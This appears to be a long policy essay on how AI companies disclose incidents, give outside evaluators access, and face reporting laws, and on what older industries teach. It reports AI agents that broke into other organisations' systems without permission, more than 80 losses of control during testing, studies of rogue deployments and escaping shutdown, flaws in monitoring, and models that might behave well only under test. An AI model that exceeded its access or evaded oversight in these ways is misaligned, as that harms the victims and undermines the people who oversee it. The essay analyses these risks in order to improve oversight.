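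Companies may also have a safety reason to keep a design secret. If a technique makes models more capable but hides their reasoning, rivals who learn that it works could copy it. METR's staff work inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could unintentionally carry such an idea from one to the other.

But secrecy also makes it harder for companies to agree not to use the technique, because they can't promise to avoid a design that nobody will describe to them. They could instead agree on the result and keep the method secret, for example by promising that every model will write out its reasoning in a form people can read. By his account, Balesni's proposal took a similar approach.

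Tight control would also be easier to defend if OpenAI had first tried milder measures and they had failed. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI could name the outsiders safety staff may consult, list the subjects they may discuss, and give them a secure messaging system that records their conversations. Employees would then have little reason to use Signal for that work, and investigators could check those records before asking anyone to unlock a personal phone.

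## What AI companies tell outsiders about incidents and risks

Few outsiders get to question an AI company's staff. Most learn about a failure only if the company announces it, the victim goes public or a journalist finds out. All three happened in 2026, when AI agents from four developers entered other organisations' computer systems without permission.

| Developer and system entered | Event | Company discovered it | Those affected learned of it | Publication | Who revealed it |
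|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, on their own | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | About 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google | May | – | – | September | The press, then Google |
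| Meta | – | – | – | 5 August | Meta |

A dash marks a date left open.

The public learned of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack eight days after the attack ended. The Medicare case took about 14 weeks to become public. Anthropic's earliest breach took 13 to 17 weeks, depending on when in April it happened, and Google's took at least 13.

OpenAI made the quickest disclosure, but the victim, Hugging Face, had already announced the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August, the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. By then the attack was already news, and staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI.

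### Two delays in the Medicare case

OpenAI's researchers asked an internal agent to look into medical spending. The agent entered a statistics website used by Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurer Medicare. It retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's delay in emailing the agency is usually given as 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That count runs from 18 June, the US date when the agent got in, to 10 September, the Australian date when the email arrived. In Australian time, the agent got in early on 19 June, 83 days before the email.

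In November, an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, they show that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company therefore took up to 54 of those 83 days to notice the incident, and at least another 29 to tell Australia.

The two delays have different causes. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs, and only then found the breach. It might never have looked without that attack. Better monitoring might have shortened the 54-day delay, but a stricter rule on telling victims would not have, because OpenAI did not yet know about the breach.

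OpenAI chose to wait 29 days before notifying the agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI explained that it wanted to finish investigating and give them a detailed account. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company needs some time to check that a breach is real, but Services Australia needed only the name of the affected website to start securing it. OpenAI's eventual email was five paragraphs long and offered a briefing and more evidence. Acting Prime Minister Richard Marles, who had met Sam Altman earlier in September, said Altman did not mention the breach.

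The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The public learned of it around 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it at the United Nations. Before then, government staff worried that OpenAI might publish the news before they were ready.

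On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", although the company aims to publish a first notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication until the victim has closed the gap in its defences makes sense. But the need to close that gap is also a reason to tell the victim quickly, and OpenAI told neither the victim nor the public for the four weeks before its email.

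### California's lawsuit and the count of 80

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of an internal culture "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also alleged that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were getting out of its test environment (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

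Bonta also called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and said it had dealt constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. No court has ruled on these claims.

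Like the error counts in the hospitals Amy Edmondson studied, the figure of 80 partly reflects how willing people were to look for failures and report them. Such counts would be more useful if companies also published how many runs they searched and what they searched for.

AI companies could also warn each other. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigured tests involving one contractor, Irregular. If companies share a contractor, the first to find a mistake in the contractor's tests has information the others need. It could share that information privately with a handful of people, so trade secrets and fear of bad publicity are weak reasons to withhold it.

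### What outside evaluators may see

A company's announcements contain only what it has decided to reveal. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has also let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. An embedded evaluator works inside a company, with access to its staff, documents or systems, and can therefore also examine how the company trains, uses and monitors models that the public never sees.

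The terms on which outside evaluators can publish vary a great deal, even for the same evaluator in the same year. When METR (2026) published its June evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. A month earlier, it had published a report on four companies without needing anyone's approval.

| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | Limits on access | Control over publication |
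|---|---|---|---|
| METR's spring report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and unpublished information on how it uses and monitors AI | Depended on what each company shared | METR wrote the report. Companies could redact their own information or drop out silently |
| Summer pilot at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI accompanied the evaluators, whose devices never left the building | A broad public summary only. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
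| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Apollo, after redactions, with restrictions on using what employees say |
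| METR at OpenAI, from November | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase | METR, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

In the spring project, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down. It published the report on 19 May, a month before the Medicare breach.

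METR disclosed the compromises it made with the companies, so readers can allow for them. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, so readers can't tell whether a fifth one started and then left. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions. To protect its working relationships, it also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither firmly supported nor very relevant. Readers can't tell what the redacted or omitted passages contained.

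After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on the week from 7 to 13 July. The team had expected two days at OpenAI but spent six there over three visits. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the team received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. The team had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work Greenblatt described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

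METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. Even honest investigators have a reason to be gentle when the company can decide not to invite them back.

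The separate summer pilot, which found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its agents, ran from 21 July to 11 August with one researcher from each non-profit. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of the findings, while the public got a summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. Withholding the full findings had a good purpose, since a complete account of a monitoring system's weak points could help someone evade it. The ban on disclosing redactions is harder to defend, because telling readers that a passage is missing gives an attacker nothing to use.

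### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In September, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets to a rival. One of the two people said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

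Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in mid-October. Six METR employees have laptops and desks at the company, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR is the only evaluator with such broad access. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish, while those in the middle tier receive more information and don't need permission. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

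Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The access may well be similar, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, who work for an authority that can fine it. Anthropic chose METR, which can apply pressure mainly by publishing what it finds, or by leaving and saying why.

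Many researchers said that OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's staff messaging system. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

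That last restriction matters more than the missing Slack account. An employee worried about a model would have to let the company know she was talking to an assessor, and OpenAI had dismissed three researchers a few weeks earlier in a dispute over contacts with outsiders. OpenAI answered that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

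*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and often approves their team members. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, which supports part of the criticism.

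The narrower scope still has some value. METR decides what to look for within the chosen training run, which is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo will examine whether training could have encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not to drop a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The third assessor, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.

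The fourth, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's help may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count a company's technical adviser as an independent check on that company.

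### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though companies give it free access to their models and credits for using them. Its funding comes from other sources, and METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. If METR displeased OpenAI, it would lose no fee, but it would lose the access it needs to evaluate unreleased models.

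Financial auditors face a similar problem, since the company they audit also hires them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed several safeguards against it:

- auditors would disclose every financial relationship with the company;
- standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor;
- people who move between AI companies and auditing firms would have to wait before starting;
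- a non-profit body with government backing would accredit auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

Brundage and his co-authors also grade audits by how much auditors have to take on trust. At the first of four levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. No AI company allowed more than this when the paper appeared in January 2026. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and his co-authors don't think the top two levels are feasible yet. Several of them work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits, but their main argument doesn't depend on that. If an auditor can't tell when a company is lying, a clean report is mostly evidence of what the company said.

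### Legal duties to report

AI companies decide whether to give outside evaluators access. Laws on AI incidents apply even to companies that don't want to co-operate, but these laws cover less than their titles suggest.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
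| What triggers a report | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | A safety incident, defined along similar lines | A serious incident, such as one that causes death, serious harm to property or lasting disruption to critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |
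| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Safety plan | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

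Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. The European deadlines come from a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

A penalty of 3 per cent of revenue would be $138 million for Anthropic, based on its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, while California can fine a company at most $1 million for one violation. The gap would be wider for OpenAI or Google.

The Medicare breach probably did not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, and the part of the definition that covers a model deceiving its developer requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it to an office in California by 27 August, 15 days after its security team recorded it. None of the three sets of rules in the table requires a developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, though privacy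 law may do so if the agent took personal data.

Bonta based his case against OpenAI on two older and more general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. Eighty violations by each of the two named defendants would come to $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The serious threat to the company is the state's request for a court order requiring it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

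### The White House Accord and Anthropic's draft bill

The US federal government has so far relied on a promise from companies. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page document, the companies commit to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board safety committee, among other things. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It also doesn't specify how an independent review should work, so OpenAI can say, perhaps correctly, that its November agreements fulfil the accord.

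Anthropic drafted a federal bill and showed it around privately until the text leaked. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, set out the strongest criticisms. The bill would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. That would undo most of the laws on these matters in California, New York and Illinois.

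The bill would let the federal government halt the training of a model only if the commerce secretary signed a detailed case and took it to one court in Washington. The government would have to show that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and the judge would not have to defer to its view. An order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin doubted whether even a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction the following year would count as imminent.

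He also found a clause that lists the states' power to halt a dangerous model but is not connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law. As written, the bill would let states keep that power. He suspects the drafters meant to take it away.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication. Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state law so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, which shut a model down. According to Wiblin, these changes would not let states themselves halt training.

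A reasonable argument for making the federal power to stop training hard to use is that some Trump administration officials are openly hostile to Anthropic and could use an easier power as a threat. Wiblin accepts this, but thinks it supports leaving the power with the states, or at least letting state attorneys general go to the same court. Letting them go to that court would keep the high standard of proof without depending on one official, and a company worried about a hostile commerce secretary would seem to lose nothing by it.

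Losing state reporting laws would matter less if equally strong federal duties replaced them, and a single national rule would be simpler to follow. But if Congress overrode the state laws and the replacement turned out to be weak, California could not fix it.

### Attackers, rivals and candid companies

Companies give three main reasons for disclosing less. The first is that the details of an incident could help someone repeat it. This is true of the method, and remains true for longer when the weakness is hard to fix. It hardly applies to whether an incident happened, when it happened or which company's agent was involved. OpenAI could have told Services Australia those facts in August without showing anyone how to repeat the incident.

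The second reason is that rivals may learn something valuable from information that is also evidence of danger. Brundage and his co-authors would give the public a summary or redacted version of an audit, and give the full version to the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator. A regulator does not sell AI models, so it has no commercial use for a model's design, though it would have to protect the audit from theft.

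The third reason is the hardest to answer. OpenAI told the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control, and he then cited 80 incidents against it. If prosecutors and newspapers only count incidents, a company that searches its records thoroughly looks worse than one that never searches, so it has a reason to search less the next year.

Prosecutors can't ignore serious incidents just because a company admitted them, but they can make hiding an incident cost more than reporting it. If the fine is $10 million and a hidden incident has a 10 per cent chance of coming out, hiding it costs $1 million on average. That is much less than the company would pay if reporting brought the full fine, but more than it would pay if a prompt report brought no fine. Aviation's confidential reporting system offers pilots a similar bargain. An AI version could also exclude recklessness and serious harm,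 and leave victims free to sue for their losses.

California's SB 53 already gives incident reports some confidentiality by exempting them from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries each year. There are so few frontier developers that anonymity will protect them even less than it would protect reactor operators. Confidential reports are useful mainly because someone with authority learns the details quickly.

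Whoever receives reports of incidents and risks has to be able to understand and act on them. Japan's nuclear regulator received a warning about TEPCO in 2000 and took two years to make it public, and Services Australia left OpenAI's email unread for a day and a half. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that California Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". An office needs such staff if it is to do more than file reports. It would also need a duty to pass urgent warnings to the affected organisations and to other developers.

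Confidential reports don't help with incidents that nobody has noticed. Under California's SB 53, the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so OpenAI's 54 days of not noticing would not have counted toward the deadline, and a company that never looks for incidents would have no duty to report them. Regulators could close that gap by requiring developers to search their agents' activity records at fixed intervals and to report both when each incident happened and when they found it.

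## Which lessons from older industries apply to AI development

Incident reports, outside inspections and whistleblower protections were common in older industries long before anyone proposed them for AI. How well they will work at AI developers depends partly on how closely developing AI resembles running a reactor or an airline.

### The case for borrowing

Kroll and colleagues think AI development closely resembles older dangerous industries, because past disasters had more to do with how people organised their work than with any one technology. They list six "unlearned lessons": organisations misjudge risk, reward the wrong things, work in a constant rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators.

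Silicon Valley Bank is an example of how a company can disregard unwelcome news. Its risk staff ran a test showing how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and the bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money. A bank has little in common with a reactor, so the case supports the claim that such failures can happen anywhere. Production pressure and the tendency for bad news to get lost should therefore work in much the same way at an AI company.

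The lesson about responsibility also applies to AI agents. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. People who only watch a machine tend to lose concentration, so an employee who supervises hundreds of agents may be a poor safeguard and a convenient person to blame.

Not all of the paper's parallels are sound. Chernobyl's operators had let the number of control rods in the core fall well below the required 15, yet the paper says that investigators found no departure from procedure.

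David Manheim, who studies AI risk, also wants AI companies to develop a safety culture, because people who don't care about safety treat audits and standards as boxes to tick. He expects this to be hard. People in AI disagree about what the risks are, and many come from universities, where few consider the dangers of their work, or from start-ups that prize speed. People also take more care when they face a danger every day or would suffer from it themselves, whereas most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. Checklists and drills suit present dangers better than future ones. Manheim suggests that companies routinely look for future risks and attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

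In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj proposes that AI companies model their self-regulation on the nuclear industry's. He thinks AI companies are hostages of one another because one that pushes ahead recklessly may force the others to follow. He still considers government regulation essential.

### Hazards that nobody can measure yet

Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, and they can support that figure with long records of how parts fail. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, explains that AI researchers have no such records, can't define all the ways a model might fail, and study systems that keep changing. He proposes instead that a safety claim should need stronger evidence when a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse.

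Rasmussen's remedy of finding the safety limit and showing it to the people who work near it works less well for AI development. Thiokol's engineers could propose 53°F as a limit because they had flight records, but nobody has a comparable number for how capable a model can become before its developers lose control of it. Some of the 2026 incidents, however, had familiar causes, such as configuration errors and a faulty monitor. A company can set limits for these and test them, much as a refinery tests its alarms.

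Unlike a mechanical part, an AI model may also hide its faults. Navaie warns that an advanced model may behave well only during its tests, so a pass might itself be a sign of deception. Workers in older industries have hidden problems too. Staff at the Texas City refinery, for example, ticked off safety tasks they had not done. Unannounced checks and independent records help against both kinds of deception. But an AI company's executives could receive a false report even if every employee were honest, which makes it more dangerous than in a refinery for information to be lost before it reaches executives. It also strengthens the case for keeping models' reasoning readable.

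Outside checks matter more for the same reason, and AI safety research seems to have few of them. Navaie examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Because the sample is tiny, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie was also the only person who assessed the papers.

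### Learning from incidents before they go out of date

AI companies have plenty of near misses to learn from, and unlike aviation authorities, they don't have to wait for someone to report them. Computer records of what their agents did make near misses more useful than in most industries, provided someone searches the records and investigates what they find.

Current rules don't ensure that. California officials said even the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that on 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for sharing incidents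 and near misses, as aviation does.

Lessons about AI models may not stay useful for long. A reactor can run for decades on the same basic design, but METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by September OpenAI had a newer model, Astra. Inspections every two years, as in the nuclear industry, would miss whole generations of models. The normalisation of deviance also becomes more dangerous when models change this quickly. NASA's managers compared each shuttle flight with earlier flights of the same design, but an AI company that takes comfort from its last model's record is relying on evidence about a different system.

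Kroll and colleagues reply that engineers already manage fast-changing software. Large internet companies use a method called site reliability engineering, in which a team agrees in advance how much failure it will accept. A service with a target of 99.9 per cent availability may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the service uses up this "error budget", the team postpones new features until it is reliable again. Executives can usually overrule the team, but the method deliberately makes this difficult and requires a review afterwards.

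An AI company could similarly agree to postpone larger training runs after its agents escape a certain number of times. The limit would be fixed in advance, like the launch criterion that Challenger lacked. A website's owner has a commercial reason to keep such a promise because customers notice outages, but an agent's escape may not hurt the developer's business if nobody outside the company finds out. Kroll and colleagues accept that pressure from regulators or the public may be needed where safety and profit conflict.

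### Who pays when one company fails

American utilities policed one another because they feared that an accident at one company could ruin them all, and that fear was reasonable. After the Fukushima disaster, Japan halted all plans for new reactors and Germany closed its 17 nuclear plants, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. An AI catastrophe might provoke a similar reaction.

So far, though, one AI company's failure has not obviously hurt its rivals' sales. The attack on Hugging Face became public in July 2026, and Anthropic earned more revenue in the three months from July than in the previous six months. Utilities in 1979 mostly served their own regions, but an AI developer can win the customers a rival loses. Bhardwaj's comparison also combines fear of shared ruin, which gives companies a reason to restrain a reckless rival, with fear of falling behind, which gives them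 a reason to copy it. Peer pressure is therefore likely to be weaker in AI than in nuclear power, at least until a much worse incident.

Insurers have less influence too. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. That is less than seven hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but the head of one specialist insurer said it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". An insurance broker quoted in *The coverage gap* thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But insurers can't price a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Small policies still do some good, because insurers often test a system before they cover it.

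The United States dealt with a similar problem for reactors in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped liability for an accident at the most that insurers could cover. Kierans and colleagues suggest capping liability for AI developers whose safety practices a federal body has certified. The cap might persuade companies to open their records, but it would also limit what they could lose from an accident. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that insurance and liability assume a company can pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible after a large enough catastrophe. The article therefore calls for licences and tests before release.

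### What peer review would need among AI companies

David Victor considers an AI version of INPO, the nuclear industry's peer-review body, in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). Victor is a professor of public policy and sits on an INPO advisory board. He would start with a few big companies working in the United States and expand later. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI would be a natural first group, since all five signed the White House accord.

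Getting newer AI developers to join an industry safety body would be harder. Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups* reports that every American reactor operator used to belong to INPO, but only one of nine new nuclear start-ups has joined. A former official of the nuclear regulator said that businesses question anything that doesn't directly contribute to profit. Large customers, such as the Pentagon or a hospital chain, could give AI developers a reason to join by buying only from members.

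Members would also need shared standards. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has drafted one for grading jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the draft scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria, including how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. What attackers can already do changes as models improve, so a 2026 score will mean something different in 2028. The draft covers only hacking, is open for comment until 21 December, and carries a warning not to rely on it yet.

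A peer-review body would need standards for the companies as well as their models. It could compare how long each company takes to notice that an agent has escaped, whether its monitors stop the agent in a drill, and what happened to the last five employees who raised a serious concern. These comparisons would remain useful when the models changed.

INPO borrows inspectors from its members, but few AI companies would lend out key engineers or let a rival's staff read their training code. Victor thinks enough top engineers care about safety to fill permanent inspector posts if the pay is good. Inspecting five companies twice a year, with ten people spending three weeks on each visit, would take 300 person-weeks, or about seven full-time inspectors. If writing the reports took as long as the visits, 14 would be enough. To stay independent, the inspectors would need salaries paid from a shared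 fund and a rule against moving straight to a company they had inspected.

Penalties are the weakest part of the design. The body could show the chief executives one another's ratings, as INPO does, but executives competing for the same customers might care little about their rivals' approval. It could also promise to report any serious finding that a member ignores to the EU's AI Office, which can impose large fines. Victor doubts that the American government can still credibly threaten to intervene, whoever is president.

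Competition law is a smaller obstacle to peer review than it seems. American law treats an agreement between rivals to restrict output as a serious offence, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could look like one. Peer review requires much less coordination, because members would share safety findings but still decide for themselves what to build and when to release it.

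Just Security reports that company lawyers still won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly because the law is too unclear. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they included only models already on sale, not the unreleased ones that inspectors would most need to see. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust worries may keep unreleased models out of such projects.

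Dario Amodei asked the government in September for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver and said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) forum whether existing law was enough.

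Members could instead describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists this review as a possible option, along with a 2014 statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. The U.S. Senate's proposed *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt good-faith sharing about AI security risks. For peer review, getting a written plan approved seems better, because it would settle the lawyers' question without protecting a wider agreement.

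The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to such a body. Its members use it to share information about Chinese competitors that copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), so rivals can co-operate when their own business is at stake. But the Forum does not inspect its members or penalise them. METR does go inside companies, but on terms that each company negotiates. In November seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a French-led text supporting independent assessments. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the announcement set no timetable or penalties.

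### Too much caution or too little control

People who draw on the same disasters disagree about what AI companies should try to prevent. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is an existential danger, which they think distracts from harms in real use. For example, they cite a program for choosing which patients needed extra care that used past spending as a measure of illness, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom hospitals had spent less. Kierans and colleagues, by contrast, compare a reactor meltdown with an AI system that escapes control and takes over, and Navaie also takes catastrophe seriously.

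If most harms are like the one in the hospital program, nuclear-style caution could delay a useful technology without preventing those harms. Inspectors watching for an escaped agent would not have checked whether spending was a good measure of illness. The investor David Sacks mocked Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Kierans and colleagues make the same point about aviation's strict software rules. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports INPO's claim that its members' costs come down, though INPO has an interest in saying so.

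The objection is a good reason not to regulate every chatbot as strictly as a nuclear reactor, but it is a weaker argument against inspecting the few companies that train the most capable models, whose mistakes could affect thousands of customers. A rule could apply the strictest checks to the largest training runs and to agents that can reach the internet, while leaving a shop's customer-service program to ordinary consumer law.

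Others think such checks would achieve too little. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Such a plan would ensure that AI far more capable than people acts as they intend. If he is right, a company could reward caution, welcome bad news and publish every incident, and still build something it couldn't control. Perrow advised against building systems that nobody can make safe.

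A good safety culture could still help a company recognise that it had reached that point. Its researchers would be more likely to say so, and its executives more likely to stop. But a rival could then carry on, so this objection is a stronger argument for a binding limit on all developers than for better management at any one of them.
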